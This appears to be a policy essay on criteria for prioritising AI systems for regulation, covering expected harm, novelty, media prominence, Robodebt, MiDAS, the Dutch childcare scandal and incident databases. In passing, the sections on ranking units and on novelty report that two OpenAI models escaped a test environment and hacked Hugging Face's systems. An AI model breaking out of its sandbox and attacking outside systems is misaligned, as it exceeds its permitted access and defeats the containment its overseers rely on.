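# Criteria for deciding which AI systems governance should address first

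## Why must governance choose which AI systems to address first?

AI governance means setting and enforcing rules for artificial intelligence. Parliaments write the laws, regulators apply them, and government testing bodies, usually called AI safety or security institutes, examine what the technology can do. They deal with both AI models and AI systems, which people often treat as the same thing. An AI model is the trained program, while an AI system is a product or service built on a model for some use, such as a chatbot or a tool for screening job applications. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, so many systems may depend on the same one.

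No public body can examine every AI system. Staff time, testing, rule-making and enforcement are limited, so whoever allocates them ranks AI systems, whether or not they write the ranking down. People often rank systems by how new they are, how much publicity they get, how many people use them or how fast that number is rising. They can also consider how bad the harm could be, how much of it a regulator could prevent, and whether anyone else is already working on it. These criteria produce quite different rankings.

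### Few examiners, many systems

The shortage is clearest in the European Union, because its AI Act gives one office strong legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, request access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit using these powers has 36 people. The Commission's own figure is slightly higher. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit. Many of the others do different work. For example, the European Commission lists a robotics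 unit among the office's six.

The EU AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributed the office's slow growth to EU pay scales, recruitment that takes months and pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 people.

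Britain has more resources. Its AI Security Institute gets £66m a year and, according to Transformer, employed about 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical staff, though it had no law comparable to the AI Act to enforce. The American testing centre, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

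Hugging Face's *Models*, the catalogue of a website where developers share AI models, listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026, or roughly 80,000 for each member of the EU's safety unit. This overstates the workload, because many entries are modified copies. For example, the top of the catalogue showed one DeepSeek model three times: the original, a compressed version and a version with its refusals removed. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a curated index of important open-weight models (those whose trained program anyone can download), is much more selective. It lists 817 models from 270 organisations, or about 20 per person in the safety unit. But it leaves out all closed models, including the ones behind ChatGPT, and all products built on either kind of model.

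Faced with numbers like these, a regulator starts with the steps that take the fewest resources. On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Such requests are a normal opening step and take far fewer resources than running tests, but somebody has to check the answers. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several civil-society groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

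Legislative and administrative time is also short. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other laws already regulate. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their national contact point would be (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). *Looking ahead* (2025), a paper on joint work between the EU and UK bodies, proposes that they agree on who evaluates which systems and pool their work on risk estimates. That would avoid some duplicated testing, but the two bodies would still have to decide which systems to evaluate first.

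### What exactly gets ranked

A ranking needs a unit, and regulators use at least five: the model, the system, the use, the developer and the type of risk.

ChatGPT falls under two EU laws at once. The European Commission has designated it a Very Large Online Search Engine under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and so applies to the service. The AI Act covers the underlying model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an analysis by policy researcher Lena-Maria Böswald, who argues that neither law can replace the other. Risks to minors or elections arise from how the service works and how people use it, while the Digital Services Act does not cover how a developer trains a model.

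Other choices of unit are just as common. The AI Act classes certain law-enforcement systems as high-risk because of their use. When the Commission followed up on a run of safety incidents in autumn 2026, it questioned two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The British institute sorts largely by type of risk. The think tank ITIF (2025) noted that the institute would no longer commit to considering bias or disinformation, and that it had always focused mainly on extreme risks such as biological weapons. The Commission also has a list of risk types, which Fortune (2026) quotes as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

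Governance can set different priorities depending on whether it ranks AI systems or the models behind them. Suppose one model powers a homework tutor, a customer-service agent and a travel planner, and each does €40,000 of expected harm a year. A different model powers a single tenant-screening system that does €70,000. Tenant screening comes first in a ranking of systems, but the shared model comes first in a ranking of models because its three products do €120,000 of expected harm in total. Both rankings are correct, and which is more useful depends on what causes the harm. If the three products fail because of the same flaw in the model, one correction repairs all of them. But if each company has deployed the model carelessly in its own way, examining the model will reveal very little.

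The choice of unit also determines what is left off the list. An inventory of products on the market, for example, omits models still in the laboratory. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems. Uuk reports that the breach fell into a murky area of EU law because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

### Criterion, proxy and threshold

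A criterion is a property that gives a reason to address one system before another. One example is severity, meaning how bad a harm is if it happens. Regulators can't measure severity directly, so they often use a proxy, which is something measurable that stands in for the property they care about. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a popular proxy for how dangerous the model might be. A threshold is a rule that applies duties to whatever exceeds a set value of the measured quantity, as when a law covers all models above a certain amount of training compute.

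Arguments about AI rules often confuse criteria, proxies and thresholds. A small model with a dangerous ability is a good objection to using compute as a proxy, but not to using severity as a criterion. A critic who complains that a rule catches dozens of harmless models may only want a higher threshold. Thresholds also sort systems into two groups without ranking the systems within either group. An office that can test five models a year and has thirty above its threshold still needs a way to decide which five to test.

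### The arithmetic of expected harm

Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up. For harms that strike people one at a time, it splits into three factors:

*expected harm = number of people exposed × probability of harm per person exposed × damage per case*

Exposure covers everyone the system could harm, including people who never use it. It differs from reach, which counts only direct users. A few hundred officials may use a program that checks benefit payments, while every claimant in the country is exposed to it.

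Here are two invented systems over one year, with damage in euros for simplicity.

| | Tax-advice chatbot | Benefit-payment checker |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Probability of harm per person | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected cases | 100 | 100 |
| Damage per case | €200 | €5,000 |
| Expected harm | €20,000 | €500,000 |

The chatbot reaches a hundred times as many people as the payment checker, but its expected harm is a twenty-fifth as large. If it reached twice as many people, its expected harm would rise to €40,000. It would have to reach 25 million people to match the payment checker, assuming nothing else changed. If a system can do several kinds of harm, its expected harm is the sum of one such product for each kind.

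In the formula, a system's reach and growth in use affect only the number of people exposed. Growth in its abilities, by contrast, can raise the probability of harm or the damage. Novelty and prominence are not in the formula. A wrong answer about tax costs the taxpayer the same €200 whether the chatbot is a week or ten years old, and whether or not newspapers write about it.

Press coverage and newness can still matter as evidence. Press reports may reveal cases that official statistics missed, which would change the estimate of probability. A system's newness is mainly a sign that the estimate is poor. Suppose the payment checker had just come into service and its error rate could be anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Its expected harm would then be between €50,000 and €5 million, and a month of testing might be worthwhile just to narrow that range.

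The formula fits a single catastrophe badly. An attack with a biological weapon that AI helped to design would either happen or not, rather than harm one user in ten thousand, and most of its victims would never have used the system. Multiplying the attack's probability by its total damage suits such an event better, but it gives a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people the same expected toll, 1,000 deaths, as a steady hazard that is certain to kill 1,000. Few governments would regard the two as equal. Regulators can learn from the records a steady hazard leaves, but this kind of catastrophe has no track record, so its probability is largely a judgement. If that judgement is wrong by a factor of ten, the expected toll is too.

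The fit is also imperfect in two smaller ways. The damage per case can rise with the number of cases. If ten thousand households in one city lose their benefits in the same week, they will exhaust charities that could have helped a hundred. And some harms, such as a slow loss of trust in elections, cannot be counted as separate cases.

Five kinds of system differ enough on these factors to pull the criteria apart:

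- A mass-market chatbot is a general assistant that very large numbers of people use for writing, advice and search.
- A companion chatbot plays the part of a friend or partner in long personal conversations.
- A biological design tool is a specialist model that helps scientists design proteins and other biological molecules, and that could also help somebody make a weapon.
- A benefit-fraud scoring system gives welfare claimants a risk score, which officials use to decide whom to investigate.
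- An unreleased frontier model is among the most capable in existence, and its developer runs it internally without offering it to the public.

The three-factor formula suits the scoring system best, since an agency can count its claimants and wrongful investigations. Without the adjustment above, the formula is nearly useless for the design tool and the unreleased model, where the worst case is one large event.

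### Where novelty, growth and prominence come from

If novelty and prominence are missing from the arithmetic of harm, it is fair to ask how they became criteria in the first place. Part of the answer lies in innovation studies, the field that examines how new technologies arise. Its most careful definition comes from Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*. They searched for publications with emerging technologies in the title, found 2,201, and narrowed these (with some additions from the reference lists) to twelve studies that actually contributed to a definition. From the twelve they drew five attributes:

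| Attribute | What it means | Studies that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Radical novelty | A new method or a new function, compared with what the field already has | 2 of 12 |
| Relatively fast growth | More researchers, funding, patents or products than rival technologies are gaining | 3 of 12 |
| Coherence | A settled identity, separate from the parent technologies | 4 of 12 |
| Prominent impact | A considerable expected effect on part of the economy or society | 9 of 12 |
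| Uncertainty and ambiguity | Outcomes are unknown, and groups disagree about what the technology is for | 7 of 12 |

Novelty here is relative to a field, so an old technology can be radically novel when it enters another one. Wireless communication began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves. It was later used in lighthouses, then broadcasting, then Wi-Fi, and each time it was new to the people who adopted it.

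A 2014 paper by Henry Small and colleagues, included in the Institute for Manufacturing's collection of definitions, *Emerging Technology*, found "nearly universal agreement" on novelty and growth as the marks of emergence. But in the sample that Rotolo and colleagues assembled, fewer studies mentioned those two attributes than any others.

The definition was meant to help analysts detect emerging technologies in publications and patents, and *Detecting Emerging Technologies in Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem Using an Indicator-based Model* (2022) uses its five attributes to do this within AI research. Rotolo and colleagues also hoped to inform regulation and the allocation of resources, but none of the attributes measures danger, and several of the twelve studies describe impact purely as economic benefit. The idea that emerging technologies need watching comes from government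 definitions. In a 2025 definition, which the Institute for Manufacturing also reproduces, the European Commission says that uncertainty about such technologies makes monitoring "even more crucial".

"Prominent impact", the attribute most likely to mislead, means expected effect, not fame. A diagnostic test that transforms the treatment of one disease qualifies even if no newspaper mentions it. Patent data can't show effects that haven't happened yet, so Rotolo and colleagues suggest reading news articles and editorials to learn what people expect of a technology. They also warn that promoters have a strong incentive to inflate those expectations, and cite press releases promising that the Segway scooter would "change walking".

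The attributes also change in different directions as a technology spreads. In the stylised pattern that Rotolo and colleagues sketch, which they did not fit to data, a technology is most novel before it has spread, when its growth is slow and its impact is low. As it takes off, growth and impact rise and novelty falls. If AI systems follow the same course, the systems that currently affect people most will tend to rank near the bottom of a list ordered by novelty.

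## Does a system's novelty show that it needs attention?

A system can be new in its method, its abilities or its use. A bank that replaces its points table for loan applications with a trained model has adopted a new method for the same job. A new ability is something no earlier system could do, such as finding software flaws that experts had missed. A new use applies an existing method in a setting where nobody has relied on it before.

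A new method can make errors harder to explain, and a new ability can make new harms possible. A new use can be dangerous even when the technique is familiar, because an error rate that hardly matters in one setting may do serious harm in another. EU law partly accounts for this. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that a system can move into the AI Act's high-risk tier when someone repurposes it for a high-risk area.

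### The case for starting with what is new

The best argument for novelty as a criterion is that regulators know least about new systems. They can usually use complaints, court cases and error rates to estimate the harm done by a system that has run for ten years, but almost none of this evidence exists for a system released last month.

Existing law may also fit a new system badly because lawmakers wrote it for something else. The EU exempts testing before release, which left the legal status of the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face unclear. That exemption is easier to defend for models that can't attack anyone during a test. The most advanced models raise this problem most often. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that these models may pose novel risks because they push the state of the art, but that less advanced models can pose systemic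 risks too, for example through their reach.

Early information about a new system can also be worth a lot. Suppose a regulator can prevent all of a system's harm by restricting it, at a cost of €1 million. An old system is known to do €545,000 of harm a year. Restricting it would cost more than it saved, and further testing would not change that. A new system has a 90% chance of doing €50,000 of harm and a 10% chance of doing €5 million, which also averages €545,000. Without a test, the regulator would leave it alone too. With a reliable test, the regulator could restrict it only in the bad case. The expected cost would then be €45,000 of remaining harm plus a 10% chance of spending €1 million, or €145,000 in total. The test is therefore worth up to €400,000 for the new system and nothing for the old one, although their expected harm is the same.

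This only works if the regulator acts on the result.

### Measuring how new a model is

Ranking systems by novelty requires deciding how much change makes a system new. This is especially hard for general-purpose models, which developers update often. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) asked when a modified model should count as a new one under the AI Act. Their study, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, which they wrote for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, concentrates on changes in behaviour. A developer can move a model to different chips, or rewrite the software that runs it, without changing its answers.

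One of their measures compares capability profiles. Testers give each model a level in each of four cognitive domains, then add up the differences, whether up or down:

*distance = |change in ability 1| + |change in ability 2| + |change in ability 3| + |change in ability 4|*

A model that goes from levels 3, 3, 4 and 2 to levels 3, 4, 4 and 4 has moved a distance of 3, the sum of the changes in each level. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single change because it adds up over successive updates, provided that later updates don't reverse earlier ones. That would make it harder for a developer to avoid review by splitting one large change into several small ones, as long as the regulator compares each version with the original.

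Another measure, Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA), compares two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. Two good models often agree simply because both are right, so the formula corrects for the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show:

*CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)*

Two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree on about 65% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, their score is 0.71. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the models agree no more often than independent ones would.

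The two measures can give opposite results. A modified model may get as many questions right as before but different ones, which lowers its CAPA score but leaves its profile unchanged. Or it may answer the easy questions exactly as before and become much better at the hard ones, which can change its profile a lot and its CAPA score only a little. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because breadth defines a general-purpose model.

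Both measures require a lot of testing, so the study also considers proxies such as the money, data or computing power that went into a modification. The Commission already uses computing power. A company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS. Pacchiardi and colleagues want experiments before anyone relies on such proxies, partly because removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one.

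Pacchiardi and colleagues regard the threshold as a policy choice and do not set one. Even with a threshold, the distance would measure how much a model has changed, not how dangerous it is. If a developer removes a model's knowledge of how to build a weapon, the formula counts that loss the same as an equally large gain. A model's propensities, meaning its tendencies to behave in certain ways, can also get worse while its abilities stay the same, but the researchers leave that to future work. They also do not treat new prompts or tools as changes to the underlying model, so a new product built on an unchanged model would score zero, however sensitive its use.

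### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, was meant to reclaim welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year, so the scheme's software divided the total evenly between the fortnights. If the average was more than the person could earn on full benefit, and the person did not show that it was wrong, the welfare department raised a debt.

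A person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose the job, claim benefits and truthfully report no income. Spreading the earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 per fortnight, so the person wrongly appears to have hidden that amount in every fortnight on benefits. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a Federal Court of Australia judge wrote that this flaw should have been obvious to senior officials, since many people on benefits have casual or irregular work.

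In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026), another judge of the same court, put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 each, by cutting their benefits, keeping their tax refunds and taking money from bank accounts. Beach also referred to many documented deaths connected with the debts. The budget package containing the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

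Robodebt used no machine learning. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the royal commission that investigated it described the automation as "a system of business rules", which stayed the same until a person changed them. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* says it was "not technically an AI system". The recitals of the EU's AI Act also exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. A European regulator who followed that definition would probably have left Robodebt off a list of AI systems to address.

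Most of Robodebt's parts were old, too. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the overview of the commission's report, explains that the department had compared its records with the tax office's for years and had sometimes used averages. Previously, though, a mismatch only led an official to examine the file, and officials examined about 20,000 a year. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week. It treated the average as sufficient proof and left recipients to disprove it with payslips up to five years old.

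Robodebt was therefore a new use of an old method, and a regulator looking for new uses could have caught it. But officials hid the change by falsely stating, in the proposal that went to cabinet, that the new approach would not alter how the department assessed income. A novelty rule that relies on agencies' own descriptions of their systems gives every agency a reason to describe its changes as routine.

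The other arguments for using novelty as a criterion are also weak in this case. There was no gap in the law, because the Social Security Act already tied benefits to actual fortnightly income. Early information was available, but officials did not act on it. In late 2014 government lawyers warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. Pilots in 2015 showed that only about 40% of people contacted the department, so it could expect to use averages for most of the rest. By January 2017 it was clear that many debts were wrong, yet that April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that the system raised accurate debts. The scheme continued for another two and a half years, even as it became less novel.

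### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and MiDAS

The Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of being inaccurate. The model adjusted itself as it gained experience. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the model flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch ones. Officials reviewed the flagged applications by hand, but nobody told them why a score was high. The authority often reclaimed a family's whole allowance over a small error.

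In *System failure in the digital welfare state*, Bouwmeester (2023) estimates that the authority wrongly treated 26,000 recipients as deliberate fraudsters. One victim was Chermaine Leysner, a student with three small children. Her bill came to more than €100,000, according to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures.

The public learned about the algorithm in 2019, six years after the authority began using it. But a regulator who had examined only the new algorithm would have missed much of what went wrong. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) dates Leysner's first letter to 2012, so the algorithm is unlikely to have selected her. BTW Media, summarising the official findings, reports that the Dutch data protection authority found unlawful uses of nationality in several separate processes. A parliamentary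 inquiry also found failures in government, parliament and the courts.

The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that Michigan's unemployment agency adopted its system, MiDAS, after a recession had drained its funds and state auditors had found that it might be missing millions of dollars in overpayments. According to Government Technology, MiDAS decided fraud cases without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, including some going back to 2007. The agency did not publish the algorithm. Lawsuits described in Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* allege that it relied on flawed assumptions, such as accepting an employer's claim that a worker had quit, which rules out unemployment benefit, even when the employer had laid the worker off. That sounds like a fixed rule, and nothing in these accounts suggests machine learning.

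Over about two years, the agency charged more than 40,000 people with fraud. It demanded the benefits back plus a fine of 400%, so someone who had received $2,000 owed $10,000 before interest. The agency later acknowledged that MiDAS had produced false accusations against about 20,000 people, and Undark reports that a partial audit found that 93% of the charges were wrong.

Human involvement reduced the error rate but left it very high. The agency also reviewed about 28,000 fraud findings in which people had played some part. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. State auditors had already found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment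 agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

The three systems score very differently on the three kinds of novelty:

| System | New method? | New ability? | New use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No | No | Yes: an average became proof of a debt |
| Dutch risk model | Yes, for a benefits office | No | Partly: a score steered existing checks |
| MiDAS | Apparently not | No | Yes: software made fraud findings alone |

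A regulator who ranked the three systems by method would have begun with the Dutch model and might never have reached Robodebt, which wronged about seventeen times as many people. A ranking by ability would have missed all three. These cases show that a lack of novelty is poor evidence of safety, though we can't use them to estimate how often old or simple systems do harm, because all three are known scandals.

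### New and existing chemicals

For forty years, American chemical law used novelty as the trigger for safety review. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before making a new chemical, but about 62,000 chemicals already in use could stay on the market without review. To require tests on one of them, the agency had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that production and exposure were substantial. The risk was hard to show without test results. By 2016 the agency had required testing for only about 200 existing chemicals and had restricted five. It tried to ban most uses of asbestos in 1989, but a federal court overturned most of the ban two years later.

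The law also favoured old products over new ones. A manufacturer could go on selling an old solvent, while a safer replacement had to go through review. A similar rule for AI would give a welfare office a reason to keep a faulty program instead of replacing it.

Congress changed the law in 2016. The agency now has to sort existing chemicals into high and low priority, mainly by hazard and exposure, and evaluate the high-priority ones, normally within three years. Congress required at least 20 of these evaluations to be under way by the end of 2019. The agency can also order tests more easily. Congress kept the review of new chemicals and made it stricter. A company must now wait for a decision, whereas before it could go ahead if the agency did nothing within the review period.

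One part of the 1976 law would suit cases like Robodebt. It lets the agency designate a "significant new use" of an existing chemical, which companies must report before they start. The comparison with AI is limited because a chemical stays the same after its review, while a developer can change a model every week. A novelty rule for AI would therefore depend much more on how large a change must be to count as new.

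### Should novelty decide what to investigate?

Defenders of novelty as a criterion can reply that regulators should use it only to choose which systems to investigate, and should use evidence of harm to choose which ones to restrict. This is better than restricting systems because they are new, since it spares harmless new products and uses novelty where early information is most valuable.

However, regulators have too little capacity to investigate. If new systems take up all the testing time, nobody gathers the evidence needed to restrict old ones, which is roughly what happened with chemicals before 2016. Separate lists for investigation and action do not solve this if old systems never reach the investigation list.

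The reply also depends on old systems having a record that regulators can consult. Robodebt's record was hard to find. Members of an appeals tribunal set aside some debts because averaging could not prove them, but the tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions. The department corrected the individual cases and otherwise continued as before.

In the worked example, testing the new system was worthwhile because its harm might be €50,000 or €5 million. The uncertainty can be just as great for a fifteen-year-old program that nobody has audited, so uncertainty about serious harm is a better reason to investigate than novelty. Novelty is a reasonable proxy for that uncertainty when a model has a new ability, but a poor one when an agency has used the same unexamined software for years. A regulator can do better by also asking when someone independent last checked a system's errors.

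This approach does not depend on whether a system counts as AI. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of a Senate inquiry's report, notes that automated decisions predate AI but raise many of the same concerns, including bias, error and a lack of transparency. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decision-making, and that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. Those recommendations would cover both a simple averaging rule and a self-learning model.

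## Does public prominence point to the most harmful systems?

A system's prominence is the attention it gets from the press, the public and politicians. Prominence is a convenient criterion because a regulator can follow it by reading the news, and because ministers and voters will ask about the systems covered there. But it indicates harm only if the systems that get the most attention also tend to do the most damage, which depends on how they attracted that attention.

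### How news coverage sets priorities

In 1968 the communication researchers Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most. The voters' ranking closely matched the amount of news coverage each issue had received. McCombs and Shaw concluded that the news strongly influences which subjects people think about, but has less influence on what they think. Researchers call this agenda-setting. The match could also arise because journalists cover what people already care about. However, *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) cites Swedish research that followed opinion over time and found that people came to see heavily covered issues as more important.

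Bruinsma and colleagues also asked who leads the debate about AI. They searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, company representatives 15 and politicians 14. Academics write a lot of opinion pieces on technical subjects, so this may not hold for news coverage in general. Bruinsma and colleagues also describe a study of English-language news in which coverage of generative AI rose sharply around major breakthroughs and policy debates. To that extent, prominence duplicates the novelty criterion, because journalists can report the launch of a new model but have no such event to report for a fifteen-year-old welfare program.

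Coverage of a risk can also lead to more coverage. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained how a risk can come to seem increasingly likely without any new evidence. People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. A shocking case is easy to remember, so people who have read about it worry more and talk about it. Others, who know little about the subject, reasonably take that worry as evidence. Some people have doubts but keep quiet because they don't want to seem indifferent to the victims, which makes the concern look more unanimous than it is. Politicians then respond with hearings and promises, journalists report those, and the case becomes even easier to remember.

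Counting news articles can mislead people about how often a harm occurs, because fifty articles may cover the same death. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched a database that the OECD compiles automatically from news reports. They looked for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, which looks like a nearly tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

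Kuran and Sunstein did not think all cascades were bad, since a campaign can draw attention to a real danger. To counter the harmful ones, they proposed giving civil servants more protection from sudden public demands and publishing scientific evidence about risks where anyone could look it up.

### Which AI risks get into the news

Two studies from 2025 measured what the news reports about AI. The first, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), collected English-language articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. It used the language model GPT-4o to identify the negative effects that each article described and sort them into seven categories of risk, which produced 36,793 negative effects from 12,385 articles. The model performed well on a sample that the researchers had sorted by hand.

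Two categories led the coverage, but their order varied by country. The figures below are shares of each country's articles, and one article can count in both columns.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use, such as cyberattacks and disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% |
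| India | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% |

A regulator who followed the news would therefore start with malicious use in London and economic harm in Johannesburg. Either choice might be right for its country, because AI use and the harms it causes may differ between the two. Allaham and colleagues did not measure harm, so they can't tell how much of the difference in coverage comes from real conditions and how much from journalists' choices.

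Their comparison of American outlets is more revealing because those outlets all report on the same country. Economic and environmental harm appeared in 40.2% of articles from outlets rated right of centre, but only 25.7% from those rated firmly right-wing. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of right-wing articles and 24.9% of left-wing ones, but counting articles this way groups different concerns together. Right-wing outlets complained about an image generator that showed America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error.

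The same researchers studied 27 countries in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025). Of 16,312 articles that described negative effects, 50.6% covered societal risks, mainly economic harm and political deception. Legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy and discrimination, appeared in 32.9%, threats to humanity's existence in 7.24% and environmental damage in 1.86%. These results are less reliable because GPT-4o was much worse at sorting risks into this study's longer list of categories. The researchers therefore reported only the six of twelve broad categories in which it caught at least 70% of the relevant cases. They left out system failures, among others.

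Both studies cover only articles in English, and paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from collecting most of the articles they found. The studies also count types of risk, not systems, so a regulator could not use either to decide whether to examine a companion chatbot before a benefit-fraud scoring system. They do show that the amount of coverage depends partly on who is reporting, which makes it less reliable as a measure of harm.

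### How harm drops out of the record

Incident databases look like a way around this, since they collect cases of actual harm. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors maintain, held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it, and the OECD's held 9,218. But both depend mainly on news reports. In their appendix, Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a case must pass to be included:

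1. The harm occurs and somebody could detect it.
2. Somebody recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. Somebody makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The case fits the database's definition of an incident.

The second stage can take years, as it did in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

Losses at each stage multiply. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1,000 people, while a biased credit-scoring system wrongly refuses loans to 100,000. The percentages below are invented.

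| Stage | Chatbot: share that passes | Cases left | Credit scoring: share that passes | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm occurs | | 1,000 | | 100,000 |
| Detection | 80% | 800 | 10% | 10,000 |
| Recognition as an AI failure | 75% | 600 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Recording | 50% | 300 | 50% | 500 |
| Reporting | 50% | 150 | 10% | 50 |
| Pick-up by the database | 40% | 60 | 20% | 10 |
| Fit with the definition | 90% | 54 | 90% | 9 |

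The credit-scoring system harms a hundred times as many people, but the chatbot has six times as many entries. No single stage accounts for this mismatch, since at least a tenth of the credit-scoring cases get through each one.

Mengesha and colleagues sort harms by how likely they are to survive all six stages:

| Chance of inclusion | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | Sudden, dramatic, new and plainly caused by AI; the victim is an individual consumer with money, English and a willingness to speak out; the sector is regulated or fashionable | An American chatbot's shocking answer goes viral; a regulator investigates a fatal crash involving a driverless car |
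| Moderate | Somebody has detected and recorded the harm, but it is hard to attribute or disclose | Lawsuits over biased algorithms; harms that academic surveys uncover; terrorism cases that governments keep secret |
| Low | Slow, subtle, widespread and hard to attribute; the victims are marginalised or remote; the sector is unregulated and keeps few records | A credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises certain postcodes |

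This list largely omits the severity of the harm. A fatal crash is both dramatic and severe, but a family that loses its benefits for two years suffers serious harm without any dramatic moment for a journalist to describe.

The habits of a few contributors distort the record further. The AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named people supplied 84% of them. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found seven incidents involving ShotSpotter, a product that American police use to locate gunfire by sound. They suspect that police systems feature so heavily partly because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports. The number of articles filed under an incident is also a poor guide to how much attention it got. One prolific submitter told the researchers that he or she stopped looking when new articles added nothing or time ran out.

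Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps, but few jurisdictions require it. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act sends reports of serious incidents to several authorities and gives none of them the job of combining or publishing the results. California has narrower rules for a handful of developers, and New York will follow in 2027. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports.

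An incident database can therefore prove that a kind of harm happens and set a minimum for how often it happens, but it can't show that a system with few entries is safe.

### Fake-nude apps and Grok

Apps that turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes were causing harm well before they became a political priority. Richards and colleagues describe two cases from 2023. In Almendralejo, Spain, somebody used an app to make naked images of young girls, which then circulated locally. At a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, students passed around fake nudes of their classmates. That case led to a police investigation and calls for new laws, but the police never recovered the images, which students had reportedly shared in private group chats.

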